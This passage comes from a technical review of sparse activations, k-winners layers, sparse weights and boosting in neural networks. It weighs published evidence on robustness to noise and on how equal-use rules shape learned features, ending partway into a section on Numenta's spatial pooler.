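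Another result from Li and colleagues suggests that top-k activations may help for reasons unrelated to the overlap of sparse codes. They replaced 80% of the training labels with random ones and tested the networks on correctly labelled photographs. The top-128 network reached 30.8% accuracy and the ordinary one 25.4%. Partway through training, the ordinary network began to memorise the false labels and its test accuracy fell, while the top-128 network kept improving. The photographs were undamaged, so a tolerance for damaged codes could not have helped. Limiting the number of active units seems to have made memorising harder, as regularisation does, and this may also explain some of the gain under image noise.

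More sparseness does not always mean more robustness, to judge from *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). Its method ranks the pathways through a network and keeps only the top share of them. With a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network for photographs, the results depended strongly on that share:

| Share of pathways kept | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C accuracy as a share of clean accuracy |
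|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 69.2% | 32.9% | 48% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 28.2% | 48% |
| 10% | 62.4% | 31.1% | 50% |
| 15% | 66.0% | 34.6% | 52% |
| 30% | 68.4% | 35.3% | 52% |
| 40% | 68.6% | 35.4% | 52% |
| 50% | 69.1% | 34.3% | 50% |

Keeping 40% raised accuracy on damaged photographs by 2.5 points and lowered it on clean ones by 0.6 points. Keeping 10% lowered accuracy on both. The hidden layers of Numenta's classifiers have activation densities between 7% and 14%, and at those densities this ResNet lost between 3 and 10 points of clean accuracy. The comparison is loose, because the ResNet's method selects pathways rather than single activations, and its other components may account for some of the gain over the ordinary network. Digits are also much easier than ImageNet, and a network can probably discard more when it has only ten classes to separate, so a density that works on MNIST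 gives little guidance for a harder task.

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, tested a top-k rule against a different disturbance, altered texture. Convolutional networks tend to recognise objects by texture, whereas people rely on shape, so the team replaced the textures of test photographs with those of unrelated images and kept the class labels. They trained a ResNet-18 with one top-k layer three times on each of two ten-class subsets of ImageNet.

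On the retextured photographs, the top-k layer raised accuracy from 49.3% to 55.4% for one subset and from 52.4% to 59.7% for the other. It also raised accuracy on the original photographs by about 2 points for both subsets. The gains on retextured photographs are larger than those under noise, but because texture changes are systematic and noise is random, a network might be robust to one and not the other.

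The layer also selects winners differently from Numenta's. Each filter keeps the strongest 20% of its own responses across the image, so filters never compete with each other, and every filter is active at the same share of positions in every image. The layer therefore uses all filters equally, which is what boosting aims for.

To test whether it matters more which responses survive or how strong they are, Li and colleagues replaced all the surviving responses of a filter with their average. The next layer then received information about where the filter had responded but not how strongly at each place. Accuracy on retextured photographs stayed at 56.8% for the first subset but fell back to 53.1% for the second, close to the ordinary network's accuracy. On the original photographs, accuracy dropped below the ordinary network's for both subsets, by 3 and 6 points. The set of winners therefore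 carried much of the information about shape for the first subset but accounted for rather little of the advantage for the second. This only partly supports the overlap argument, which treats units as all-or-nothing.

### Sparse weights in larger networks

Researchers have tested sparse weights more than k-winners layers, since many want smaller networks to reduce costs. A fair test has to separate the effects of sparseness and size, because removing 90% of a network's weights makes it both sparser and smaller, and either change could affect its robustness.

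Timpl and colleagues met this requirement with their wider but sparser networks. The connections were random and stayed fixed throughout training, as in Numenta's networks. The team tested a simple network with one hidden layer, a VGG11 and a ResNet-18 on damaged versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. The damage included blur, reduced contrast and pixelation. For simpler tasks, the gain from moderately sparse weights came at lower levels of sparseness.

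VGG11 began to have trouble learning as its weight density approached 10%, because too few connections linked one layer to the next. The ResNet, whose shortcuts carry signals past each layer, did not have this difficulty. Numenta's sparsest speech network trained well with a hidden weight density of 10%, but only one of its layers was that sparse. Removing weights just before training worked better than removing the smallest weights from a finished network. The finished network's robustness declined sooner, apparently because it had no chance to adapt to its missing connections.

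Graesser, Evci and colleagues (2022), in *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested networks that learn to play Atari games from screen pixels. After training, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 30 to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 255. They compared sparse and dense networks that had equal numbers of weights and played about equally well without noise. Two of their sparse methods, SET and RigL, rewire the network during training by dropping weak connections and growing new ones. SET chooses the new connections at random, and RigL picks those with the largest gradients.

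With 10% of the standard number of weights, RigL networks withstood heavy noise better than dense ones in every game. With 50%, the results were mixed. The dense network was the most robust in Qbert, but sparse ones were more robust in Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. SET networks usually did worse than RigL networks. Under light noise, all the networks differed little. Graesser and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

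Smaller networks also generally withstood heavy noise better than larger ones, whether or not they were sparse. If this also holds for digit classifiers, the much smaller sparse network in the 2019 one-layer MNIST comparison would have had an advantage from its size alone.

The most extensive comparison is by Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training*. They trained several kinds of network, including transformers and video classifiers, with methods that rewire connections during training. Their summary compares three such methods with dense training in nine settings:

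| Test data | Network | Weight density | Dense | Range over three sparse methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | VGG16 | 60% | 73.32% | 73.32–73.64% |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet34 | 60% | 51.65% | 51.78–52.56% |
| TinyImageNet-C | EfficientNet-B0 | 60% | 15.42% | 15.82–16.50% |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet50 | 90% | 38.38% | 38.64–38.72% |
| ImageNet-C̄ | ResNet50 | 90% | 40.38% | 40.50–41.44% |
| ImageNet-3DCC | ResNet50 | 90% | 43.62% | 43.87–44.46% |
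| ImageNet-C | DeiT transformer | 90% | 54.68% | 54.73–55.15% |
| Damaged UCF101 videos | 3D ResNet50 | 90% | 51.14% | 52.71–53.57% |
| Damaged UCF101 videos | I3D | 90% | 53.58% | 55.00–56.30% |

Wu and colleagues write that every sparse method beat dense training in every setting, but one of the 27 comparisons is a tie, at 73.32% on CIFAR-10-C. None favours dense training. This consistency is more impressive than the gains, which are small, with a median of about half a point and a maximum of 1.1 points for photographs and 2.7 for video. The networks keep 60 or 90% of their weights, so they are much denser than Numenta's hidden layers, which keep 10 to 40%.

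Wu and colleagues report larger effects for noise. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, one method improved accuracy under impulse and Gaussian noise by nearly 25% relative to the dense network, whose accuracy is low under such heavy noise. If the dense network classified 10% of the images correctly, for example, a 25% improvement would raise accuracy to 12.5%.

Wu and colleagues also looked for the reason by filtering clean test images. Slow changes in brightness across an image give the broad shapes, and rapid changes give fine detail and edges. When they removed fine detail, the sparse networks lost less accuracy than the dense ones. When they removed the broad shapes, both kinds of network lost accuracy equally. The sparse networks had evidently learned to rely less on fine detail, which pixel noise damages most. This explanation does not depend on how rarely sparse patterns overlap.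 If it also applies to Numenta's networks, sparse weights would protect them from pixel noise but not from, say, a slow change of lighting across the image.

### Lateral inhibition and the blurring of noise

Neurons in the brain compete through inhibition, which a k-winners layer crudely imitates. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, November 2026) tests a different version. It adds to each layer a rule modelled on the Game of Life, in which a cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The rule, which training cannot change, averages the layer's input over the eight positions around a unit, then raises or lowers the unit's output depending on that average and on how active the unit already is. The number of active units isn't fixed, and units don't compete for a limited number of places, so the rule is only distantly related to k-winners.

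The rule nevertheless produced a gain similar to Numenta's in a similar network. Cohen and Gilmore's small convolutional network has two layers with 32 and 64 filters, as in the larger sparse MNIST network. Under a mixture of Gaussian, impulse and shot noise, it classified 91.7% of images correctly with the rule and 76.4% without it. Clean accuracy fell by about one point on handwritten digits and letters, and by a few points on clothing and Japanese characters. On CIFAR-10, with a much deeper network, the gain under noise shrank to less than ten points, though clean accuracy rose by 0.8 points. In a graph network, which treats each pixel as a node linked to its neighbours, the rule helped against Gaussian and impulse noise but made results worse under shot noise.

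Cohen and Gilmore then replaced the rule with a simple blur, which mixes the average of the surrounding inputs into each unit's output. Depending on its strength, the blur brought accuracy under noise to between 87.2% and 90.9%, which is 71 to 95% of the gain. An older filter modelled on the visual system reached 86.7%. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on the form of inhibition. Averaging over neighbours cancels much of the random noise, and many rules do some averaging. This agrees with what Wu and colleagues found about fine detail. Ahmad and Scheinkman did not compare their networks with a dense network that blurs its input, though a blur weakens noise such as light grey specks on a black background.

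In a second experiment, Cohen and Gilmore replaced the digit's pixels with random values, and in a separate test did the same to an equal number of background pixels. With noise on the background, the network with the rule scored 96.3% and the plain one 67.0%. With noise on the digit, the plain network did better, scoring 74.4% against 60.5%. The network trained with the rule had learned to ignore the background but depended more on the digit. This matters for digit tests in general, because most pixels in MNIST are background. Noise scattered evenly over the image mostly lands there, so a network that ignores the background will score well even if it is fragile to noise on the digit. Whether k-winners networks gain their advantage in the same way is unknown, but the test would be easy to run on them.

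These results warrant caution because inverting the contrast or changing the input scaling can cancel or reverse the effect, and because Cohen owns the pending patent on the method. Cohen and Gilmore also trained a simple network without convolutions, with and without the rule, until both versions had equal clean accuracy. The rule then helped on three datasets and made no difference on the fourth. The plain network kept becoming more robust with longer training, while the network with the rule did not. A comparison of two networks under noise can therefore depend on when training stops, even if their clean accuracy hardly changes.

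How a form of inhibition affects robustness can also depend on the shape of the network, even within one family of networks and one task. *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026) describes artificial neurons whose inputs arrive on branching trees, like the dendrites of real neurons. It compares shunting inhibition, which roughly divides a signal, with simple addition and subtraction. On CIFAR-10, shunting preserved more accuracy under pixel noise when the trees had several levels of branches, and less when they had only one. It was also more sensitive to multiplying the whole image by a constant, a change that has little effect on a k-winners layer.

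### Training on noisy data

The usual first step in making a classifier withstand noise is to add noise to its training images. Ahmad and Scheinkman did not compare their networks with ones trained this way. Their design is useful because it doesn't require knowing in advance what the noise will look like, but a comparison would show how much of its advantage in robustness remains when a dense network has trained on digits with the same kind of noise.

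A network's design can still improve robustness when the network is also trained on noise. *The Neuromorphic Supremacy* (2026) reports tests of convolutional networks and vision transformers on images with impulse noise, with and without a biologically inspired filter in front. Adding a medium amount of noise to the training images improved every model but did not change their ranking. When the training noise matched the test noise, the best combination of filter and transformer still reached 91% accuracy at a noise level where all the convolutional models fell below 60%. These tests don't show whether the same holds for k-winners layers, since the filter cleans the image before the classifier receives it.

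Training on noise also complicates the link between sparseness and robustness, because it can produce sparse activity by itself. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units to reconstruct clean CIFAR-10 data from versions with added Gaussian noise. Although nothing in the training rewarded sparseness, fewer units responded to each input as the noise increased, up to a point.

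This happens because a ReLU unit passes on much more noise when it is on than when it is off. Suppose the noise added to a unit's sum has a standard deviation of 1. If the sum without noise is 2, the unit is on and passes about 96% of the noise variance to the next layer. If the sum is −2, the unit is off and passes only about 0.6%, from the rare shifts above 2. Training on noise therefore pushes each unit to stay well below zero by default and, when it has to respond, to jump well above zero, where noise is unlikely to switch it off. A similar gap between winners and losers keeps the set of winners stable in a k-winners network, but here training creates the gap around ReLU's fixed cutoff.

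Training on noise also changes the weights. All units receive the same noisy input, so units with similar weights make similar errors, which add up in the next layer, while units with dissimilar weights make more independent errors. According to Bricken and colleagues, training on noise therefore encourages units to specialise in distinct features that vary strongly across the data. In the networks they trained on whole images, many units came to detect edges at particular places and angles, or bright spots with dark surroundings, much like cells early in the visual system.

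In that network, the units ended up with nearly the same negative bias and overall weight size. A roughly fixed number of them then responded to each input, and none permanently stopped responding while the sparse solution was forming. The result looks much like a k-winners layer, but without boosting or a k chosen in advance.

The sparseness was weaker when the task was classification. With moderate noise, the share of active units fell from 66% to 55% or 45%, depending on the noise level. After Bricken and colleagues gradually removed the noise and continued training, final accuracy on clean data was 94.3%, compared with 93.4% for a network never trained on noise. They suggest the effect was weaker because sorting images into ten classes tolerates more interference between codes than reconstructing each image does. If so, Numenta's classifiers may also need sparse codes less than a memory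 or reconstruction network would.

Bricken and colleagues also injected noise in front of the large blocks of units in each of three layers of a small language model. The share of active units fell from 17% to 6%, from 18% to 2% and from 30% to 13%, with no significant loss of performance once the noise was removed. But when they trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 photographs with noise and then without it, its accuracy on new images was about 62%, compared with 82% for the ordinary version. Many of its units had also died, so the network as a whole looked sparser than its working units were. Reviving the dead units did not restore the accuracy, and they suspect that convolutional layers don't suit this kind of training. The noise in that experiment was far stronger than a network would normally train on, so the 20-point loss is not typical of the method.

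If networks become sparse by learning to handle noise, a correlation between sparseness and robustness does not show which causes the other. Bricken and colleagues infer that their networks are more robust from having trained them on noise. They did not force units to be sparse and then measure the benefit. They do not claim greater robustness to adversarial perturbations, and they note that a k-winners defence failed against attacks designed for it.

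Experiments that impose sparseness come closer to a causal test. The cleanest is Li and colleagues' transformer experiment, in which only the limit on active units differs, and it suggests a real but small benefit. Bricken and colleagues' own results also show that a network can train on noise without becoming sparse. Sparse codes did not appear with activation functions that have no clear "off" state, such as the sigmoid. Even with ReLU, one training method left about half the units active on an easy dataset.

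Greater robustness can even come with denser activity. *Beyond topography* (2025) describes convolutional networks trained with a topographic regulariser, which encourages neighbouring units to resemble each other. These networks withstood noise in their weights better than ordinary ones did, and noise in the images slightly better, mainly when the image noise was strong. Their units output zero less often and responded to more inputs on average. The paper attributes the robustness to activity that varies along fewer independent directions, which lets many units carry overlapping information. This is nearly the opposite of what boosting and sparse codes aim for.

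## What equal use should do to the features units learn

A unit that responds to exactly one feature wins as often as that feature occurs in the data. Boosting pushes every unit towards the same win rate, so it conflicts with learning one feature per unit whenever features differ in frequency. Ahmad and Scheinkman argue that equal use reduces false matches, but this concerns the capacity of the whole layer, not what each unit represents.

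### Ten units and eight features

Suppose a layer has ten units and one winner per input, so the target duty cycle is 10%. Every input contains exactly one of eight features, and inputs with the same feature are identical. One feature occurs in half of the inputs, another in 20%, and each of the other six in 5%.

| Feature | Share of inputs | Units without a constraint | Units with strictly equal use |
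|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| Second most common | 20% | 1 | 2 |
| Six rare features | 5% each | 1 each | 3 in total, two features per unit |
| None (idle units) | – | 2 | 0 |

Equal use also permits other arrangements. For example, each rare feature could share a unit with part of the most common feature, but this would produce six mixed units instead of three. Every arrangement has some mixed units, because a rare feature fills only half of a unit's quota.

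Equal use makes the winning unit harder to predict but no more informative about the feature. Without the constraint, the feature can be identified exactly from the winner, which gives 2.26 bits of information. With equal use, the winner's identity has 3.32 bits of entropy, the maximum for ten units, but only 1.96 of those bits are about the feature. The other 1.36 reflect which of several duplicate units happened to win. High layer entropy is therefore not evidence that the units have distinct meanings.

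Equal use has a similar effect on the overlap between codes, which it lowers by giving different winners to inputs that ought to share one. Two random inputs share a winner 30.5% of the time without the constraint and 10% of the time with it. This looks like an improvement by the overlap formula, even though all the shared winners in the unconstrained layer came from pairs of inputs with the same feature. Under equal use, such pairs share a winner only 28% of the time if chance decides which duplicate wins. Pairs with different features, which never shared a winner before, now do so 2% of the time.

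A participant in the Numenta forum thread *Boosting in HTM and new ways* argues the opposite: boosting brings more columns into use, so each has to represent fewer things. That is right if the layer would otherwise have collapsed onto a few units. Suppose only three units ever won, one for each of the two common features and a third for all six rare ones. Equal use would reduce the third unit's features from six to two. Boosting can therefore make units more specific than in a collapsed layer, but less specific than in a layer that learned well without it.

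Some networks learn well while leaving units idle. In the network from *Pre-integration lateral inhibition enhances unsupervised learning* (Spratling and Johnson, 2002), an active unit blocks its preferred inputs from reaching other units. When given 32 units for images made up of 16 possible bars, the network assigned one unit to each bar in all 25 runs, and most surplus units stayed uncommitted. The bars were all equally frequent, so the test does not show how the network would handle common and rare features. Spratling and Johnson also criticise an earlier learning rule that assumes a fixed probability for every pattern, because it suits only tasks in which all patterns are equally common.

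### When splitting a common feature is worthwhile

The two idle units in the example add no error because eight units already represent every input perfectly. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) shows how unusual this is. It studies image encoders that replace each vector of measurements with one of K stored codes, and measures the squared error of the replacement. If K codes cannot bring the error to zero, then under mild conditions every solution with the lowest possible error uses all K codes. However, an encoder can use every code and still have a larger error than necessary.

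Real images almost never repeat exactly, so using an idle unit could usually reduce error. But this theorem counts a code as used if it has any chance of being chosen. It therefore supports reviving dead units, but not making all units win equally often.

Suppose the most common feature has five equally frequent subtypes, as when people write the same digit in five ways. Its five units can then take one subtype each, and the split reflects real differences between inputs. Giving two subtypes separate units while merging two rare features lowers the squared error only if the subtypes are more than 71% as far apart as the rare features. The threshold is below 100% because each subtype occurs in 10% of inputs, twice as often as a rare feature.

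Training can split common features even without a rule for equal use. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analyse sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations using a few active units at a time. If each feature is either present or absent, loss is lowest when each feature gets one unit, starting with the most common. The rarest features get none when the units run out.

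The result changes if a common feature varies continuously, like a position on a circle. Additional units can divide the circle into smaller and smaller arcs, and each division lowers the loss a little. In one simulation with a single continuous feature, an autoencoder with 100 million units learned only 3 million features because most of its units represented the continuous one. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real autoencoders behave this way. When the toy features also varied in strength, the small autoencoders they trained did not divide them up, and adding units soon stopped helping.

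### More units and more winners

With more units, equal use causes less merging and more splitting. In a layer of 100 units with one winner per input, each unit should win 1% of the time. The most common feature then takes up 50 units, the next 20, and each rare feature five, so every unit can represent a single feature. Only features that occur in fewer than 1% of inputs must share a unit. Natural data usually contain many such features, because a few categories are common and many are rare.

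When more than one unit wins per input, a group of units can identify a feature even if none of its members can do so alone. If two of the ten units win each time, the target rises to 20%. Four units form six pairs, one for each rare feature. Each of these four units then wins for three rare features, or 15% of inputs, and reaches 20% by also winning for a tenth of the inputs with the most common feature. The other six units can cover the remaining inputs so that every unit wins exactly 20% of the time and no two features produce the same pair. The layer loses no information about the features, but each of the four units responds to four different features.

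The same arithmetic restricts what the hidden units in Ahmad and Scheinkman's MNIST network can represent. Each digit makes up about 10% of the images, so a unit that responded to only one digit could never reach the target duty cycle of 14.3%. Because 100 of the 700 units win for each image, the average unit must win for more than one digit, and strictly equal use would require this of every unit. In the sparse speech network the target is 10%, so a unit could reach it by winning for every recording of one word and no others. These figures assume that the features are whole digits and words. A stroke shared by several digits could occur in 14.3% of images, and a unit that won only for those images, and for all of them, would meet the target exactly.

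### Conscience and the density of prototypes

Equal win rates were already a goal in the 1980s in competitive learning, where each unit stores a prototype, a typical example of the inputs it wins. The unit whose prototype is closest to an input wins, and training moves that prototype a small step towards the input. DeSieno, in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning* (1988), wanted each of N units to win with a probability close to 1/N, which he considered the best code with one active unit. He added a bias that counts against units that win too often, as if they felt guilty:

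bias = C(1/N − p)

Here p is the unit's recent win rate and C sets the strength of the rule. The algorithm subtracts each unit's bias from the squared distance between the input and that unit's prototype, and the unit with the smallest result learns.

DeSieno tested the rule with 15 units on random numbers between 0 and 1, most of them near 0. Ordinary competitive learning had not spread the prototypes properly after 32,000 inputs. With the bias, they divided the data into about equally probable regions after 3,200. In another test, he left a gap in the data between 0.2 and 0.4 and started all prototypes at 0.5. Without the bias, a single prototype crossed the gap and then won every input on the far side. This kind of collapse makes the forum participant's argument plausible.

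DeSieno's bias was strong. With C = 10, a unit that never wins gets a bias of 0.67, which lets it learn from an input 0.8 away, on a scale of length 1, in place of a rival that matches the input exactly and wins at the target rate. DeSieno still reports a residual bias against units in crowded regions. Some inequality is unavoidable if ordinary learning would make the win rates unequal, because the bias that counteracts this learning is zero when all units win equally often. Numenta's boosting has the same limitation, since all its boost factors are 1 when every unit is on target. A larger C or β brings the win rates closer together but doesn't make them exactly equal.

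Frequency-sensitive competitive learning, which Ahalt and colleagues introduced in 1990, multiplies the distance by a factor that grows with the unit's win rate. According to Villmann and Claussen, in *Magnification Control in Self-Organizing Maps and Neural Gas*, the original version aimed at equal win rates but missed them. Galanopoulos and Ahalt (1996), in *Codeword distribution for frequency sensitive competitive learning with one-dimensional input data*, proved what it does instead when there are many prototypes. The density of prototypes is proportional to a power of the density of the data:

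prototype density ∝ (data density)^a

Equal win rates require a = 1, which means that a region with ten times as many inputs gets ten times as many prototypes. If the multiplying factor is the win rate raised to the power f, then a = (3f + 1)/(3f + 3). Without correction (f = 0), a is 1/3. It rises to 2/3 at f = 1 and approaches 1 only as f grows without limit.

The value 1/3 is also the one that minimises squared error for one-dimensional data. For data that vary in d dimensions, the corresponding exponent is d/(d + 2), a result of Zador's. Consider two regions of the same size and shape, with inputs ten times as frequent in one as in the other:

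| Dimensions | Ratio of prototypes, least squared error | Ratio of prototypes, equal win rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 10 |

Equal use thus gives too many prototypes to common inputs and too few to rare ones, but this imbalance nearly disappears in high dimensions. Extra prototypes there reduce the error within a region so slowly that the best allocation is nearly proportional to the number of inputs in each region.

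*Theoretical Aspects of the SOM Algorithm* (Cottrell, Fort and Pagès, 2007) argues that Zador's exponent applies to prototypes drawn at random and only approximates the best placement. This seems too strong, at least for separate regions with evenly spread data. The paper itself states that the least possible error with n prototypes falls as n to the power −2/d. Dividing a fixed number of prototypes between such regions to minimise the total error gives exactly Zador's exponent, d/(d + 2).

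This is the best theoretical case for equal use, and it seems to contradict the ten-unit example because the two treat features differently. In the example, all inputs with the same feature are identical, so extra units for a common feature don't help. The density results assume many prototypes in each region and inputs that vary continuously, so every extra prototype helps. They also use squared error as the measure of success, and a layer can reduce squared error by dividing a common category finely, whether or not a person would recognise the pieces as features.

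Deep networks can also achieve equal use by learning different features. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, show that several popular methods for training vision networks without labels favour features that divide the data into groups of about equal size. They pasted a handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph, with the most common digit in about 20% of the images and the rarest in about 6%. A network trained to form equal groups discarded the digit's identity. When they instead matched the expected group sizes to the digit frequencies, the network kept it.

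The effect also appeared without pasted digits. Assran and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet using batches that contained only two or eight of the 1,000 classes, though each image was as likely to appear as before. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 18 points for the three methods that favour equal groups, and by less than one point for two methods that do not. They visualised the prototypes learned by one method and found that these had shifted from object classes towards shape, pose and texture. Assuming unequal groups instead does not always help. It improved results after training on a dataset of plants and animals with very unequal classes, but sharply lowered most results after training on ImageNet, whose classes are nearly balanced.

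This is less likely to make a k-winners classifier discard a feature. The unlabelled methods build the preference for equal groups into the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so the whole network adapts to it. Boosting changes only which units win and is not part of the loss. Training on labels also penalises a classifier for discarding anything it needs to tell the classes apart.

### How strongly boosting enforces equal use

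At the strength Ahmad and Scheinkman used (β = 1.5), boosting is far too weak to enforce strictly equal use. A unit that wins half the time still beats one that wins 5% of the time if its sum is more than 1.96 times as large. With the spatial pooler's β = 100, its sum would have to be 3 × 10¹⁹ times as large, so it would almost never win.

A unit whose sum is r times another unit's keeps winning until its duty cycle exceeds the other's by ln(r)/β. If its sum is twice as large, the gap is 46 percentage points with β = 1.5 and 0.7 points with β = 100. In the ten-unit example, an idle unit could take inputs from the unit for the most common feature only if it responded to that feature at least 47% as strongly. No boost could make it win if it did not respond at all. Splitting therefore requires units that already respond somewhat alike, which is most likely at the start of training, before they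 have specialised.

Weak boosting also has a limited effect on a unit that only needs to get into the top 100. Suppose that one of the 700 hidden units has sums that vary half as much as the other units' sums, and that the others' sums follow a normal distribution and win at the target rate of 14.3%. Without boosting, this unit would win 1.6% of the time. Its win rate would settle at 3.5% with β = 1.5 and at 13.6% with β = 100. If β fades from 1.5 at the default rate in Numenta's code, the unit's win rate after 20 epochs is 1.8%, almost the same as without boosting.

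### Winning now and learning for later

Boosting changes which units represent the current input and, because only winners learn, which inputs shape each unit's weights. DeSieno separated these effects. An unbiased contest determined his network's output, so the best-matching prototype always represented the input, and a biased contest determined only which unit learned. In a k-winners layer, a single boosted contest determines both. A unit that wins only through its boost displaces one with a larger sum and then learns from an input it fits relatively poorly.

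In competitive learning, each such win moves the unit's prototype towards the input. If a unit for a rare feature begins to learn equally often from inputs with the most common feature, its prototype settles about halfway between the two kinds of input and represents neither well. Pressure for equal use could therefore make a unit that had a single meaning polysemantic.

In a classifier, the effect of a boosted win on a unit depends on the error signal. If the unit's output supports the correct class, training tends to raise its sum for similar inputs, and it may become a regular winner for the common feature, mixing that feature with those it already detects. If its output supports a wrong class, training lowers that sum, so the unit needs a larger boost to win such inputs again. If the network already classifies the input with confidence, the error signal is small and the unit hardly changes.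 The ten-unit example shows what strictly equal use would require, but not which of these outcomes gradient descent will produce.

Because β fades, the outcome depends on what happened early in training. Units that have come to share a common feature can keep their shares after boosting has faded if each now responds best to a different version of it. If they are still near-copies, the one with the largest sums wins most of the inputs in a layer with one winner, and the others stop learning from those inputs. A unit that merged two rare features does not automatically separate them again, because the end of boosting removes the pressure to merge but adds no pressure to split. Some implementations never remove the pressure to merge. By default, Numenta's sparse version of MobileNet, a compact image classifier, keeps β constant throughout training.

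## What boosting did in the spatial pooler

The most detailed measurements of boosting come from Numenta's earlier algorithm, the spatial pooler, and Ahmad and Scheinkman rely on them for the claim that boosting evens out how often units win. The main study, *The HTM Spatial Pooler* (Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins, 2017), measured how evenly the algorithm used its units, how well its codes withstood noise and how stable they were. It used a boosting strength of β = 100, far higher than in the classifiers, so the effects of boosting should be much easier to see.

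### How the spatial pooler learns

The spatial pooler turns a list of bits into a sparser one. Its units, called columns, are either on or off. Each column has a possible connection to every input bit within its reach, and each connection has a permanence between 0 and 1. A connection works only if its permanence is above 0.5. Permanences start at random values, so about half of a column's connections work at first. A column's overlap is the number of active inputs to which it has a working connection. The algorithm multiplies each overlap by the column's boost factor, and the columns with the largest products win and turn on. In the 2017 study, about 2% of the 1,024 columns won for each input.

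Only winning columns learn, using a Hebbian rule that strengthens connections between elements that are active together and needs no labels or error signal. A winning column raises the permanence of its connections to active inputs by 0.1 and lowers that of its connections to inactive inputs by 0.02. These gains and losses balance when an input is active in a sixth of the column's wins, so a connection tends to survive if its input is active more often than that.

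With this rule, columns that win early can go on to win more often. Yuwei Cui, the first author of the 2017 study, explained why in a reply to Paul_Lamb in *Understanding Boosting in Spatial Pooler*. An active column tends to extend its connections to inputs that often occur together with those it already has, so it wins for more inputs. His preliminary results suggested that this happens when parts of the input are correlated. When all inputs were random and independent, the wins spread over the columns naturally.

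Numenta's software also helped idle columns by raising the permanences of columns with too little overlap. This second mechanism was on by default in the 2017 experiments. It probably does not explain the results, because Numenta reported in the forum thread *The HTM Spatial Pooler* that rerunning the experiments without it made no difference.

### Before and after learning

For their first experiment, Cui and colleagues made 100 random patterns with 2 to 20% of the bits active and presented them repeatedly. To measure how evenly the columns won, they averaged an entropy over all columns:

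entropy of a column = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

P is the share of inputs for which a column wins. Since the number of winners is nearly fixed, the average entropy is highest when all columns win equally often. It rose from 0.1221 bits per column before learning to 0.1320 afterwards, out of a maximum of 0.1345. Before learning, about 30% of the columns won for none of the 100 patterns. Afterwards, almost every column won for two of them.

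The rise in entropy looks small because idle columns lower the measure only slightly. If 30% of the columns never won and the rest won equally often, the average entropy would still be about 0.125, or 93% of the maximum. The 30% figure, however, overstates the initial imbalance, because about 13% of the columns would win for none of the 100 patterns even if every column had the same 2% chance of winning for each one.

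To test robustness, Cui and colleagues switched off some of a pattern's active bits, switched on the same number of inactive ones and counted how many winners stayed the same. Their noise index is the average share of winners that remain as the noise goes from 0 to 100% of the active bits. It rose from 0.254 to 0.652 with learning. After 40 passes through the patterns, changing 40% of the active bits had no effect on the output.

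Cui and colleagues credit the Hebbian rule with this gain. Learning would help by widening the gap in overlap between winning and losing columns. Suppose an input has 100 active bits and each column starts with working connections to a random half of all bits. A typical overlap is about 50, give or take 5, and the top 2% of columns have overlaps of about 60 or more. Many losing columns are just below that, so a little noise replaces many winners. A column that has learned the input has working connections to all 100 active bits, so its overlap is still 60 if noise removes 40 of them.

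The comparison does not isolate boosting, because learning and boosting began together. The inputs were also random patterns, for which, according to Cui, wins spread naturally across the columns. The noise test used patterns that the columns had already learned, whereas Ahmad and Scheinkman tested their classifiers on digits and recordings that were not in the training data.

A high noise index doesn't show that a code is useful. Cui and colleagues warn that a spatial pooler can achieve good noise robustness by always using a small set of columns. If the same 20 columns won for every input, the index would be a perfect 1, but the winners would carry no information about the input. Entropy can mislead too, because choosing winners at random would give high entropy but a different code each time the same input appeared. Cui and colleagues therefore also measure stability, the average share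 of an input's winners that stay the same between tests, and advise considering all the measures together. Boosting could look harmful on the noise index alone, since it prevents a few columns from winning every time.

### Switching boosting off

Cui and colleagues compared boosting with no boosting by predicting taxi demand in New York from real data. The spatial pooler received the number of passengers in the current half hour, the time of day and the day of the week, coded as bits. Its winners went to a sequence memory, a separate algorithm that learns which codes tend to follow one another. A small classifier then turned the memory's state into a forecast. The system learned continuously during a single pass through the data.

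The spatial pooler with both learning and boosting gave the most accurate forecasts throughout. With learning but no boosting, it did about as well as one with fixed random connections. Without boosting, many columns never won, and Cui and colleagues argue that the sequence memory makes more errors when it learns from codes that use the columns so unevenly. When Yuwei Cui introduced the exponential boosting rule on Numenta's forum, he said that about 50% of the columns went unused on the taxi data without boosting. He also reported better predictions with the new rule on other datasets.

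This is the clearest evidence that boosting improved the performance of a Numenta system. However, it concerns prediction, not noise, and the benefit may depend on the sequence memory. The test also didn't include boosting without learning. Boosting might help by giving different inputs more distinct codes, by letting more columns learn, or both.

A participant in the forum thread *Spatial Pooler Implementation for MNIST Dataset* also compared boosting rules, using a spatial pooler that classified over 95% of digits correctly after one pass through the training images. Exponential boosting gave the best accuracy on validation images, followed by a logarithmic rule. But the entropy of the wins was highest without boosting, even though boosting is supposed to spread wins more evenly across columns. These were one user's informal tests, so both results are weak evidence. If both are right, boosting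 improved accuracy for some reason other than more even use of the columns.

### Bars, crosses and digits

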